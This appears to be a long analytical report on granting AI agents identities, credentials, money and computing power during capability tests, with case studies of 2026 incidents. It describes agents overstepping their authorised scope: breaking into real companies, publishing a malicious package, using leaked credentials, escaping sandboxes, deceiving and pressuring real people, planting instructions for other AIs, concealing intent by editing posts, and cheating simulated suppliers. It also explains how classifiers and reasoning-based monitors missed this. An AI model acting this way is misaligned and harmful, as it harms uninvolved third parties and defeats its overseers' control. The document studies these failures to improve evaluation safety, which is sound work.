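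Withholding an identity doesn't stop a model from opening an account if it can find a service with weak checks. It may slow the model down, and it still keeps most models from opening a bank account. A tester who wants to be sure that a model opens no accounts has to block the registration pages, not just withhold an email address and phone number.

The model seems to have treated the checks as part of the exercise. At action 81 it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet", then talked itself out of this idea at the next step. Later it speculated that the simulation might include text-message services. This guess had some basis, since RepliBench includes such a service.

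Anthropic also replayed the run up to action 81 and asked Mythos 5 why it was carrying on. The model said, among other things, that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. In the actual run, when it was asked for a phone number, it looked for one. Perhaps it didn't count a phone number as identity verification, but its stated intention to stop is a poor substitute for a technical limit.

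### The price of a phone number

Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number because it had no money, though it would have needed only a little. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes a market in which vendors use banks of SIM cards to receive verification codes for their customers' accounts. Over the year to July 2025, the average price of one verification was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo identification rules apply.

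When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Virtual numbers are cheap, but platforms now recognise many of them. At $0.26 an attempt and a 21% success rate, a verified account would cost about $1.24 on average if the attempts were independent. They may not be, because some platforms block an internet address after a failed registration.

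A tester who gives a model a few dollars to spend freely may therefore also have given it phone verification, and so a supply of false accounts. This could change a score greatly, as putting a program on a server did in the earlier example. If a tester withholds phone numbers but allows spending, they should record whether the model could have bought from these vendors, and should block the vendors unless there is a good reason not to.

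### Leaks, leftovers and deception

Credentials can give a model more access than the tester expects. Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but at about action 30 it first got online with a login that it found inside the exercise and that looked like part of the scenario. Later, a security company's scanner leaked credentials to the model while installing the package, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. A tester who lists only the credentials given to the model will miss both cases.

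Accounts on outside services also survive the end of a run, because resetting a sandbox deletes the files inside it but doesn't close an account on GitHub. In a UK test in July 2026, one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The later agents had help that the earlier one didn't, so the tester can't treat the runs as separate attempts at the same task.

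OpenAI (2026) reports that in this test GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. It also tried to get around limits on account recovery and the number of requests, and registered accounts with domain-name and tunnelling services. A tunnelling service gives the public internet a route to a private machine. The model used its account with one to expose a server running inside its test environment, which undid part of the sandbox's isolation. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

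Some of the harm falls on people outside the test. In the UK test, an agent invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer of a real software project. Afterwards, AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. Smaller deceptions also do harm. A support worker who answers a message from an invented customer wastes time, and the company may become more suspicious of its next real customer.

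### Narrow permissions, expiry and revocation

Testers can limit the damage from the credentials they grant by restricting what each one permits, setting it to expire, and revoking it if something goes wrong.

Suppose a model has to update a website. With the password to the hosting account, it can change the site, but it may also be able to delete other sites, read invoices and create new users. The tester can instead issue a token that only permits changes to that one site. The hosting company then checks each request and refuses any that the token doesn't permit. If the token leaks, whoever finds it can still damage that site, but can't use it to change the others.

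Expiry limits how long a leaked token remains useful, but the tester has to match the token's lifetime to the task. A one-hour token would end a 20-hour run early, and a careless reader of the log would mistake this for the model's failure. To avoid this, the tester can issue short-lived tokens and have software outside the sandbox renew them until the run ends. That software can also attach the token to approved requests, so that the model uses the token without seeing it. The model then can't post the token in public, although it can still misuse approved requests.

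Revoking a credential makes the service reject it from then on. This works quickly, but it can't withdraw a message, a published package or a copied file. The tester also has to look for anything the model created with the credential. If the token let the model add users or issue more tokens, those may keep working after the original stops. The safest approach is to withhold those powers and to close the whole account after the run instead of only revoking the token.

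Under Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe, ordinary customers can let an agent spend money without showing it their card number. By default, Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider. A tester could also hide the card number from the agent, even if that limit doesn't suit the test.

Tight permissions can also cause false failures if the task needs a permission the tester left out. As with software environments, the tester can check for this by having a person complete the task with the same token.

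None of this controls an account that the model registers for itself. Such an account has every power that the service gives a new customer, with no expiry date, and the tester may not know it exists. To control such accounts, testers have to watch the network for registrations and record each new account as it appears, so that someone can close it before the next run.

### Lending a real person's identity

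Some services deal only with a named person or firm, so testing what a model does with a bank account requires using somebody's identity. The case for lending the model an identity is the same as for granting it other resources, which is that a likely misuser would have them. Lending an identity is also becoming normal outside testing, since every user of Cloudflare's service lends an agent some of the benefit of a verified identity.

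Consent is the main difficulty. A volunteer can accept risks to their own name and credit record, but can't consent for the people who will believe they are dealing with the volunteer. Employees of a testing company may also find it hard to refuse to volunteer. An identity is harder to revoke than a token, so if the model runs up debts or sends abusive messages, the volunteer may have to deal with the consequences for years.

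Whether a model should use a person's account depends largely on whether it acts for the person or pretends to be them. If the person opens the account, the service allows agents to use it, and the model doesn't hide what it is, the arrangement is like giving an assistant access to an employer's account. It is defensible as long as the account exists only for the test and the person can close it at any time. Where the service accepts firms as customers, the testing organisation should use its own identity instead of an individual's.

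Letting a model impersonate a volunteer to an unsuspecting bank is much harder to justify, and the tester would learn little from it. If the tester supplies a real passport and photograph, the model only has to upload them, so passing the bank's identity check is no evidence that it could have done so without that help. A simulated check can test whether the model can forge the documents, without deceiving anyone.

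A simulation can't show whether the forgery would fool a real bank's system, and a regulator might have good reason to find out. In that case, the tester needs the agreement of the company that runs the check. A bank or identity-verification firm could let the model try to pass its real checks with an invented or volunteered identity, then cancel any resulting account. Its staff might not know which applications came from the test, but the firm would have agreed to the deception in advance.

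## Money and rented computing power

An agent with a budget can pay for some of the things it can't do itself. If it programs badly, it can hire a programmer, and if it can't find a free email provider, it can buy a phone number. A budget can therefore replace almost any other grant, and the tester may not know in advance which one it will replace.

GPT-4 used its small debit-card balance in 2023 to hire a person, and newer agents have hired teams. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, opened a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, managed by an agent named Luna. According to blooloop, Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and security camera feeds. It posted job listings, held phone interviews and chose the staff. The shop's sales are evidence about Luna's management, but the employees did the physical work that Luna could not.

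An agent with money can also get past a limit the tester was relying on. In one trial in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Qwen 3.8 reached its email provider's sending limit, bought a subscription to a second provider and sent another 113 messages.

### The agent's money and the tester's bill

The money an agent can spend is separate from what the tester pays to run the model, which is often more. Bottleneck Labs, a start-up, gave seven agents $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The agents spent about $360 in total, while running the models cost about $2,800.

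Running costs averaged $400 per agent, or $133 a day. If the agents had paid these costs themselves, $300 would have lasted an average of 54 hours, so a typical agent would have run out of money before the trial ended. The agents might have behaved differently if they had known they were paying, but a test that leaves out these costs can make an agent look much closer to supporting itself than it is.

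A single loss figure can be confusing. In Bottleneck Labs' earlier trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent's balance fell from $350 to $250.50 in 24 hours, yet the headline loss is $447. The difference of about $350 is presumably the cost of running the model. The agent had unlimited tokens, a generous grant of computing power that does not appear in its bank account.

### Four ways to grant money

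| Form of money | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Play money | How well the agent plans and budgets, over many repeated runs | Whether real sellers and customers would deal with it |
| Prepaid card or balance with a cap | Whether it can finish a real task at that price | Whether it would have succeeded with more |
| Purchases that need approval | What it would choose to buy | Whether it would have come to harm without the person checking |
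| Open account | How it manages a large budget over months | How it copes when money is short |

Few real accounts have no spending limit. Luna's credit card had a budget of $100,000, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. In a test lasting a few days, a budget that large works much like an unlimited one, because the agent is unlikely to spend it all.

### A simulated business and a real shop

Two vending businesses from 2025 provide the closest thing to a matched comparison between play money and real money. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a simulated vending machine. Anthropic and Andon Labs then ran Project Vend, which put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

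| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Money | A simulated $500, less a $2 daily fee | Real stock and real payments |
| Suppliers | AI-written replies, using facts about real wholesalers | Andon Labs staff acting as the wholesaler |
| Customers | A formula based on price, season and weather | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
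| Physical work | A second AI agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Length | Up to 2,000 messages, usually 5 to 10 hours | About a month |
| Result | Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 in cash and stock | The shop lost money |

In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on average than the one person who tried the task, who finished with $844. But its results varied widely. In its worst run, it thought an order had arrived before it had, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. It sold nothing but still finished with $476, more than each of four other models averaged. A tester therefore needs to report sales as well as the final balance, which can hide a complete failure.

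Several other models made the same mistake about deliveries. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model's memory filled up and when it stopped selling, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the collapses.

The real shop failed in other ways. Anthropic reports that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, reports that this phase lasted a month.

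Vending-Bench had missed most of this because its customers were simulated by a formula and couldn't ask for a discount or claim that a colleague had got one. Andon Labs later added some of what it had learned from real machines to a second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business and customers who demand refunds. The new version is harder, but it still includes only the kinds of problems its designers thought of.

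Project Vend was partly simulated. Claudius, the model in the trial, couldn't send real emails with its email tool and didn't know that its wholesaler was Andon Labs. The trial is good evidence about how the model dealt with customers but much weaker evidence about whether it could have found and paid a supplier on its own.

### Why the shop improved

In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and opened machines in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius now had software for tracking customers, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers those instructions among the most effective changes, but concedes that the customers, its own employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals.

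Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase. The profits therefore don't show that the agent could have run the business with its own card. A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went much worse. According to Futurism, the agent started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, which helped ruin the business. The reporters were trying to trick the agent, so this result may be as unrepresentative as the profits.

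Anthropic also tried having a second agent approve financial decisions. This "CEO" cut discounts by about 80%, but tripled refunds and granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. When purchases in a test need approval, a person or a fixed rule is a better check than another copy of the model.

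None of these comparisons isolates the effect of real money. Vending-Bench and Project Vend used different models, tools and customers, and Project Vend's second phase changed several things at once. To measure the effect, a tester would have to run the same agent from the same starting point and change only whether the money is real. Andon Labs' "digital clones" could come close. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes how they copy the state of a real business into a simulation so that testers can repeat a situation many times.

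### Simulated and real businesses in 2026

Scores on the simulation have risen a lot. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent again starts with $500 and runs its machine for a simulated year, and it is scored only on the money in its bank account at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

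Some of the profit came from cheating simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories when bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. It isn't clear whether the models would cheat a real supplier, because they may have detected that nobody would lose anything.

At least one model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the original paper about how the simulation calculates sales, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model, which came 12th, suspected that failed suppliers and customer complaints were part of the test. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, though that caution may have been unrelated to its suspicions.

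In December 2026 Andon Labs published results from a test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each used real money to start five businesses of their own devising. Fable did better at selling than the other two, which were its newest rivals. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. The rules banned cold outreach (contacting strangers to sell to them).

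| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. When the score is profit and most attempts lose money, an agent can win by hardly trying. Fable, which ranked well below the top in the simulation, made nearly all the sales. With only 12 sales in total, this result is weak evidence about which model is better at running a shop, but it is a reason not to use simulation rankings to predict results in real trade.

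The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models, with individual losses from $18 to $503. Their losses plus their revenue imply that they spent about $3,570 of the $15,000 available. Most of the agents spent far less than their limit, so more money would probably not have helped them, although more time might have. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial spent only 17% of their money, and their only revenue was $5 that one of them paid itself. Almost all of them chose to sit idle for most of the 72 hours.

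Larger budgets have allowed agents to make more expensive mistakes. Andon Labs gave an agent running on Google's Gemini $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the agent had spent over $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. It had arranged the electricity and the permits for outdoor seating, but had also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Some of the loss was the ordinary cost of opening a café, and a few weeks is too short a trial to tell how much came from bad management.

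### Raising money in the AI Village

Most of these trials give agents money at the start, but the AI Village tests whether agents can raise it themselves. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes how four agents, each with its own computer, spent 30 days in 2025 collecting money for a charity of their choice. They shared a chat room with human viewers and raised about $2,000.

The 2026 agents were much more capable but raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, since most of the 2025 donations came from people following the project. Viewers could also no longer join the chat to prod or help the agents, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, gemini-3-1-pro, one of the agents, also mentions a strict rule against unsolicited outreach.

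The total fell even though the agents improved, because it depended more on public interest than on skill. The 2026 figure is still the better measure of what agents can raise by themselves. To compare years, a tester would have to keep the audience, the chat and the outreach rules the same, but the tester can't control the audience.

### Rented computing power

Computing power deserves its own entry in a list of grants because a model cannot run without it. As long as the developer owns or rents the machines, it can switch the model off. A model that could rent a server, copy itself there and pay the bill could keep running without anyone's consent.

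Renting a server may be easy for an AI, since the models in RepliBench did well at it on an imitation cloud service, but paying for it every month is harder. GPT-6 Astra's simulated vending machine profit of about $15,000 in a year comes to $41 a day, while the agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial cost an average of $133 a day to run. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a vending machine is a very small business and a smaller model on cheap hardware would cost less. But none of the 15 real businesses in December earned enough to cover even its expenses apart from running the agent.

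These trials are evidence only about how well agents can earn money through honest trade. An agent that breaks into other people's computers, as some did in the replication tests described earlier, can get computing power without paying for it.

A simulated cloud provider lets a tester cheaply study how an agent maintains its rented machines. The tester can speed up the clock so that a month of bills arrives in an hour, then see whether the agent notices that its credit is running out, shuts down machines it no longer needs and moves its work before the provider cuts it off. The tester can also raise prices or make a server fail. The simulation can't show whether a real provider would accept the agent's payment, have a suitable machine free, or suspend the account for suspicious activity. A real account in the tester's name, with strict limits, can show whether a suitable machine is available,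 but not whether the provider would have accepted the agent as a customer.

### What a spending cap limits

A cap on cloud spending limits the total amount of computing but not how fast the agent uses it. At $2.50 an hour per machine, $50 buys 20 hours on one machine or one hour on 20 machines. If the tester is worried about an agent running many copies of itself, the number of machines it can run at once needs its own limit.

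A spending cap has to block further charges once it is reached. Some cloud budgets only send a warning, and charges can take hours to appear. If an agent rents 20 machines at $2.50 an hour each and the charges appear six hours late, it will have spent $300 before the tester learns that it has passed a $50 limit. Prepaid credit is safer if the provider cuts off service when it runs out. An instruction to the agent is weaker than either control. Claudius's prompt, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, but that warning couldn't have blocked a payment.

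Even a perfectly enforced spending cap limits only the money that leaves the account. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, Qwen 3.8 had a budget of $300 and sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. The company voided the invoices after people complained about the agent's emails. The trial's seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total, annoying many people at very little cost.

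Agents can also take on debts. Claudius and its CEO were ready to fix the price of 400 pounds of onions months ahead and pay the customer the difference if the market price rose. The initial value was only $260, but the possible loss had no fixed limit, and US law bans contracts of this kind. A staff member stepped in. A tester who wants to limit the harm therefore has to restrict invoices, contracts, credit and hiring separately from spending.

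Andon Labs takes on the risk when Luna hires people. Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers Luna chose are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

### A budget of $50

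Suppose an agent has to use a rented machine to train a small program to recognise plant diseases in photographs. For illustration, assume each attempt costs $30 and has an independent 40% chance of reaching the required accuracy.

| Budget | Attempts the agent can afford | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 0 | 0% |
| $50 | 1 | 40% |
| $60 | 2 | 64% |
| $150 | 5 | 92% |

If the agent succeeds with $50, the test shows that this model, with these tools and accounts, can do the job for no more than $50 plus the cost of running the model. One success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. The tester also has to check what the agent bought. If it paid a freelancer $45 for a finished program, it has shown only that it can commission the work. This would still count as autonomy under METR's definition.

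A failure with $50 is harder to interpret. That budget pays for one attempt, which has a 40% chance of success, but another $10 would pay for a second attempt and raise the chance to 64%. With $25 the agent would always fail because it couldn't pay for even one attempt, and so would an expert who had to pay the same price. Neither failure shows that the task is beyond the model, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model could easily find the extra money.

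Backlund and Petersson varied the starting balance in Vending-Bench to test how the budget affected sales. GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items with $100 than with $500. It sold slightly more with $2,500, but the five runs varied too much to be sure the difference was real. The test covered one weak model in one simulated business, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent with too little money can't get started, and extra money is of little use once it can afford what it needs.

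A tester can raise the budget until the score stops improving, as Terminal-Bench's maintainers did with time and memory. If larger budgets would be too risky or expensive, the tester can instead estimate the cost of the cheapest known method and report it alongside the result, for example that the agent had $50 and failed a task that costs $30 to attempt.

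## What a model can reach and what it is authorised to touch

An agent with a bank card and an internet connection can reach many systems whose owners never agreed to take part in a test. In 2026, models under test broke into some of these systems and tried to deceive people who maintained other such systems. Explaining how this happened requires distinguishing three boundaries that a tester can easily confuse.

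A model's technical reach is everything its actions can affect, given its network connection, its credentials and any flaws in the sandbox. Its stated reach is what the tester has told it about its technical reach, for example that it has no internet access. Its authorised scope is the systems it may touch and the actions it may take, as agreed by the tester and the owners of those systems.

Suppose a tester builds an imitation company network of 20 machines and asks a model to find a file hidden on one of them. In the simplest sound design, the model can connect only to those 20 machines, the tester tells it so, and it is authorised to attack all of them. The model can't harm anyone outside the test, however badly it behaves.

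If a wrong setting connects the model to the internet, the model can reach much more than it is authorised to touch, and outsiders have to rely on its restraint. If the tester has told the model that there is no internet access, it also has a reason to mistake a real website for part of the exercise. Accurate instructions remove that reason, but outsiders still depend on the model following them.

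The opposite mismatch occurs when the model can't reach something it needs. If the machine holding the file is switched off, for example, the model fails for a reason unrelated to its ability. It may also look for targets elsewhere, as several models did in 2026 when they met this kind of obstacle.

### Tests that were meant to be offline

Irregular, a firm that builds cybersecurity tests for AI companies, supplied capture-the-flag exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of incidents at three AI companies, highlights this contradiction between prompt and environment. The authorised scope was also unclear, because none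 of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack or limited where it could search.

After OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on July 21, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents, involving six runs, that it hadn't noticed before. The two affected organisations that it had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

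In August, while preparing transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found some that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other cases as serious.

### How the Claude models responded to signs of reality

Each incident involved a different Claude model, and the four responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Anthropic studied three of them in depth by replaying a run from a chosen moment, changing some of what the model saw, and recording what it did next.

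Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its run attacking the intended target, a fictional company, without success. It then found a real company with almost the same name, recognised that the website was real, and attacked it anyway. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same real company was attacked in all four runs of this exercise.

When Anthropic paused the replays and asked, Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. It had inferred its authorisation from the matching name and from being able to reach the site, so it was treating technical access as permission.

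The replays suggest that this inference mattered more than doubt about what was real. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% after Anthropic added a registration record showing that the business was years old. The rate fell to 23% when a notice on the company's system forbade access, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. It fell to zero when a direct note from the operator prohibited access.

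After its long search for an account, described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the PyPI software registry. During the run, it usually called its surroundings simulated, and it clearly interpreted only about 1% of the results it saw as coming from real systems. Anthropic later showed each result in isolation to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of them to have come from real systems.

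Stronger evidence that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but not noticeably less likely to act. The model abandoned its original upload method only after Anthropic inserted a line stating explicitly that the service was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

Reminders about scope lost much of their effect within three turns. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task immediately before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When three of the model's own turns came in between, it stopped in 40%. The original run had 1,881 actions, so a single instruction near the start might have had little effect by the end. But this experiment didn't test a limit in the original prompt, which a model might give more weight than a message partway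 through.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet it could see was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company's name. In July Anthropic saw this as encouraging because the newest of the three models then under review had behaved best. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the name, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have stopped by chance in the original run.

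Anthropic got far better results by giving the research model a command for ending a task that had become impossible. In every replay with this command, the model quit within four turns of losing its target.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It recognised that it could no longer solve the task and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, without success. It also got into a third party's machine, changed the settings and read one person's private information, and it rarely considered that the machine might have nothing to do with the exercise.

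Three of the four incidents therefore began after the intended route had failed. In two of them, the target was no longer available. A tester could have detected this by checking during the run that the task was still solvable.

OpenAI reports a similar incident at Irregular, in which a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. A model that had been told it had no internet access broke into the real website. It also found credentials and used them to operate the site.

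### Internet access granted on purpose

In July 2026, AISI connected its agents to the live internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

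Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The Mythos 5 count is the number of runs left after subtracting the one that produced both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions.

These agents had more guidance about scope than Claude had at Irregular. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI had authorised them to attack only those networks, but it hadn't told them what they were allowed to do on the internet.

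That omission matters because one website can host both permitted and forbidden actions. The connection was meant for actions like downloading a tool from GitHub, and clearly not for submitting malicious code to a stranger's project there. Opening an account is less clear-cut. AISI counted GPT-5.6 Sol's account registrations as unsanctioned because they were with real services outside the simulated network and the task didn't require them. A list of permitted addresses can't distinguish between actions on the same site, so an authorised scope has to specify actions as well as systems.

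In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. The agent invented people to vouch for the code, sent messages and files to real people, and planted instructions meant for other AI systems. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

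The project's maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment, which limited the effect. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28, three days after the activity began. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI names several contributing causes:

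- The agents were persistent. They kept looking for ways to finish a difficult task, and some of those ways involved deceiving people, although nobody had told them to deceive.
- Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe there was no solution within the intended scope.
- Internet access was open, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had accepted this risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
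- The agents had no explicit instruction to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to limit how they used the internet. AISI had not thought it clear that models with safety training needed one.

Some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

### The incidents compared

Also in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of isolation and attacked Hugging Face, the company that runs the dataset-sharing site mentioned earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

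This is the only one of these cases on which METR has published an independent review. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents joining the attack although they recognised it was out of scope for their tasks, so unclear permission is a poor explanation for what they did. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates under review and could redact non-public information. METR has also agreed to investigate the Claude incidents, and AISI is sharing the transcripts from its own test.

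Google and Meta have also had incidents, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite in their investigation for AISI. In Meta's case, a model hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

| Test | Technical reach | Instructions | Safeguards switched off | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
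| Claude at Irregular | Open internet, by mistake | A simulation with no internet; no list of systems in scope | Cyber classifiers and the usual monitoring | Unauthorised access to outside systems in seven runs | Anthropic searched old transcripts |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Open internet, by mistake | No internet access | Some normal safeguards | Break-in at a real website | Irregular found it and told OpenAI |
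| AISI's cyber ranges | Open internet, on purpose | Networks in and out of scope, but no rules for using the internet | Cyber classifiers | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs; no known harm | General security monitoring |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Isolated by design, but the models broke out | Complete assigned security tasks | Some normal safeguards | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI traced it to its models at least a week after it began |

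In the first three rows, the model could reach the internet without defeating the sandbox, so a stronger container or virtual machine would have made no difference while the network connection stayed open.

### Safeguards switched off during testing

The testers in all four rows had weakened the safeguards that normally protect the public. The most important of these are cyber classifiers, separate filters that detect and block dangerous security work. Testers turn them off to measure the model's ability. If a filter blocks every attack, even a highly capable model scores zero, and the tester learns nothing about what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting around the filter.

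The Claude models at Irregular still had their safety training, which turning off the classifiers doesn't remove. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack much of that training, but it didn't use them here. The incidents therefore also tested whether safety training would keep the models within authorised limits without the classifiers.

Leaving the classifiers on would probably have prevented the first three incidents, but it would also have stopped the tests. Anthropic later ran three versions of its cyber classifiers on the transcripts of those incidents. Each version would have ended the session within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a cyberattack exercise.

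A filter that checks individual actions might allow more of the exercise to continue. The one in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the filter had instructions to allow. A filter can't reliably enforce an authorised scope without information about which systems are in it.

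A monitor that relies on a model's written reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic also tested an automatic monitor that reviews transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about half. Written reasoning is still useful for working out why a model failed.

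### A failure of the set-up or of the model

Anthropic changed its view between July and September on whether this was mainly an operational mistake or an alignment failure, meaning that the model itself behaved in ways its developers didn't want.

| | July assessment | September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Cause | "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" | A configuration error, which exposed a second failure in the models' behaviour |
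| Claude's talk of simulation | A false belief, arguably a reasonable one | The product of biased reasoning, and weak evidence of what Claude believed |
| The research model's decision to stop | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly a lucky outcome |
| Prevention | Better isolation and monitoring, and probably a prompt that set out the scope | Isolation would have prevented the incidents, but models should behave well when it fails |

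There is a good case for blaming the set-up, because a capture-the-flag exercise requires a model to attack something and Anthropic had told Claude that everything within reach was simulated. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website doesn't prove that a target is real. The Next Web blames the evaluation supply chain, since one outside firm built all four exercises in which Claude went wrong.

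Similar reasoning applies to AISI's test, in which the agents had open internet access and classifiers were disabled. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's technical report on both conditions and calls it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets.

But the set-up doesn't explain why models behaved so differently under similar conditions. Five of the seven models in AISI's test took no unsanctioned actions, though AISI ran most of them only a few times. A false claim about internet access can't explain what Mythos 5 did in that test either, because AISI had provided the access openly. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic attributed the incident in AISI's test to failures in both security controls and model behaviour.

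Controlled comparisons also suggest that the rate of harmful behaviour depends on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope and measured how often a model took at least one severely harmful action.

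| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
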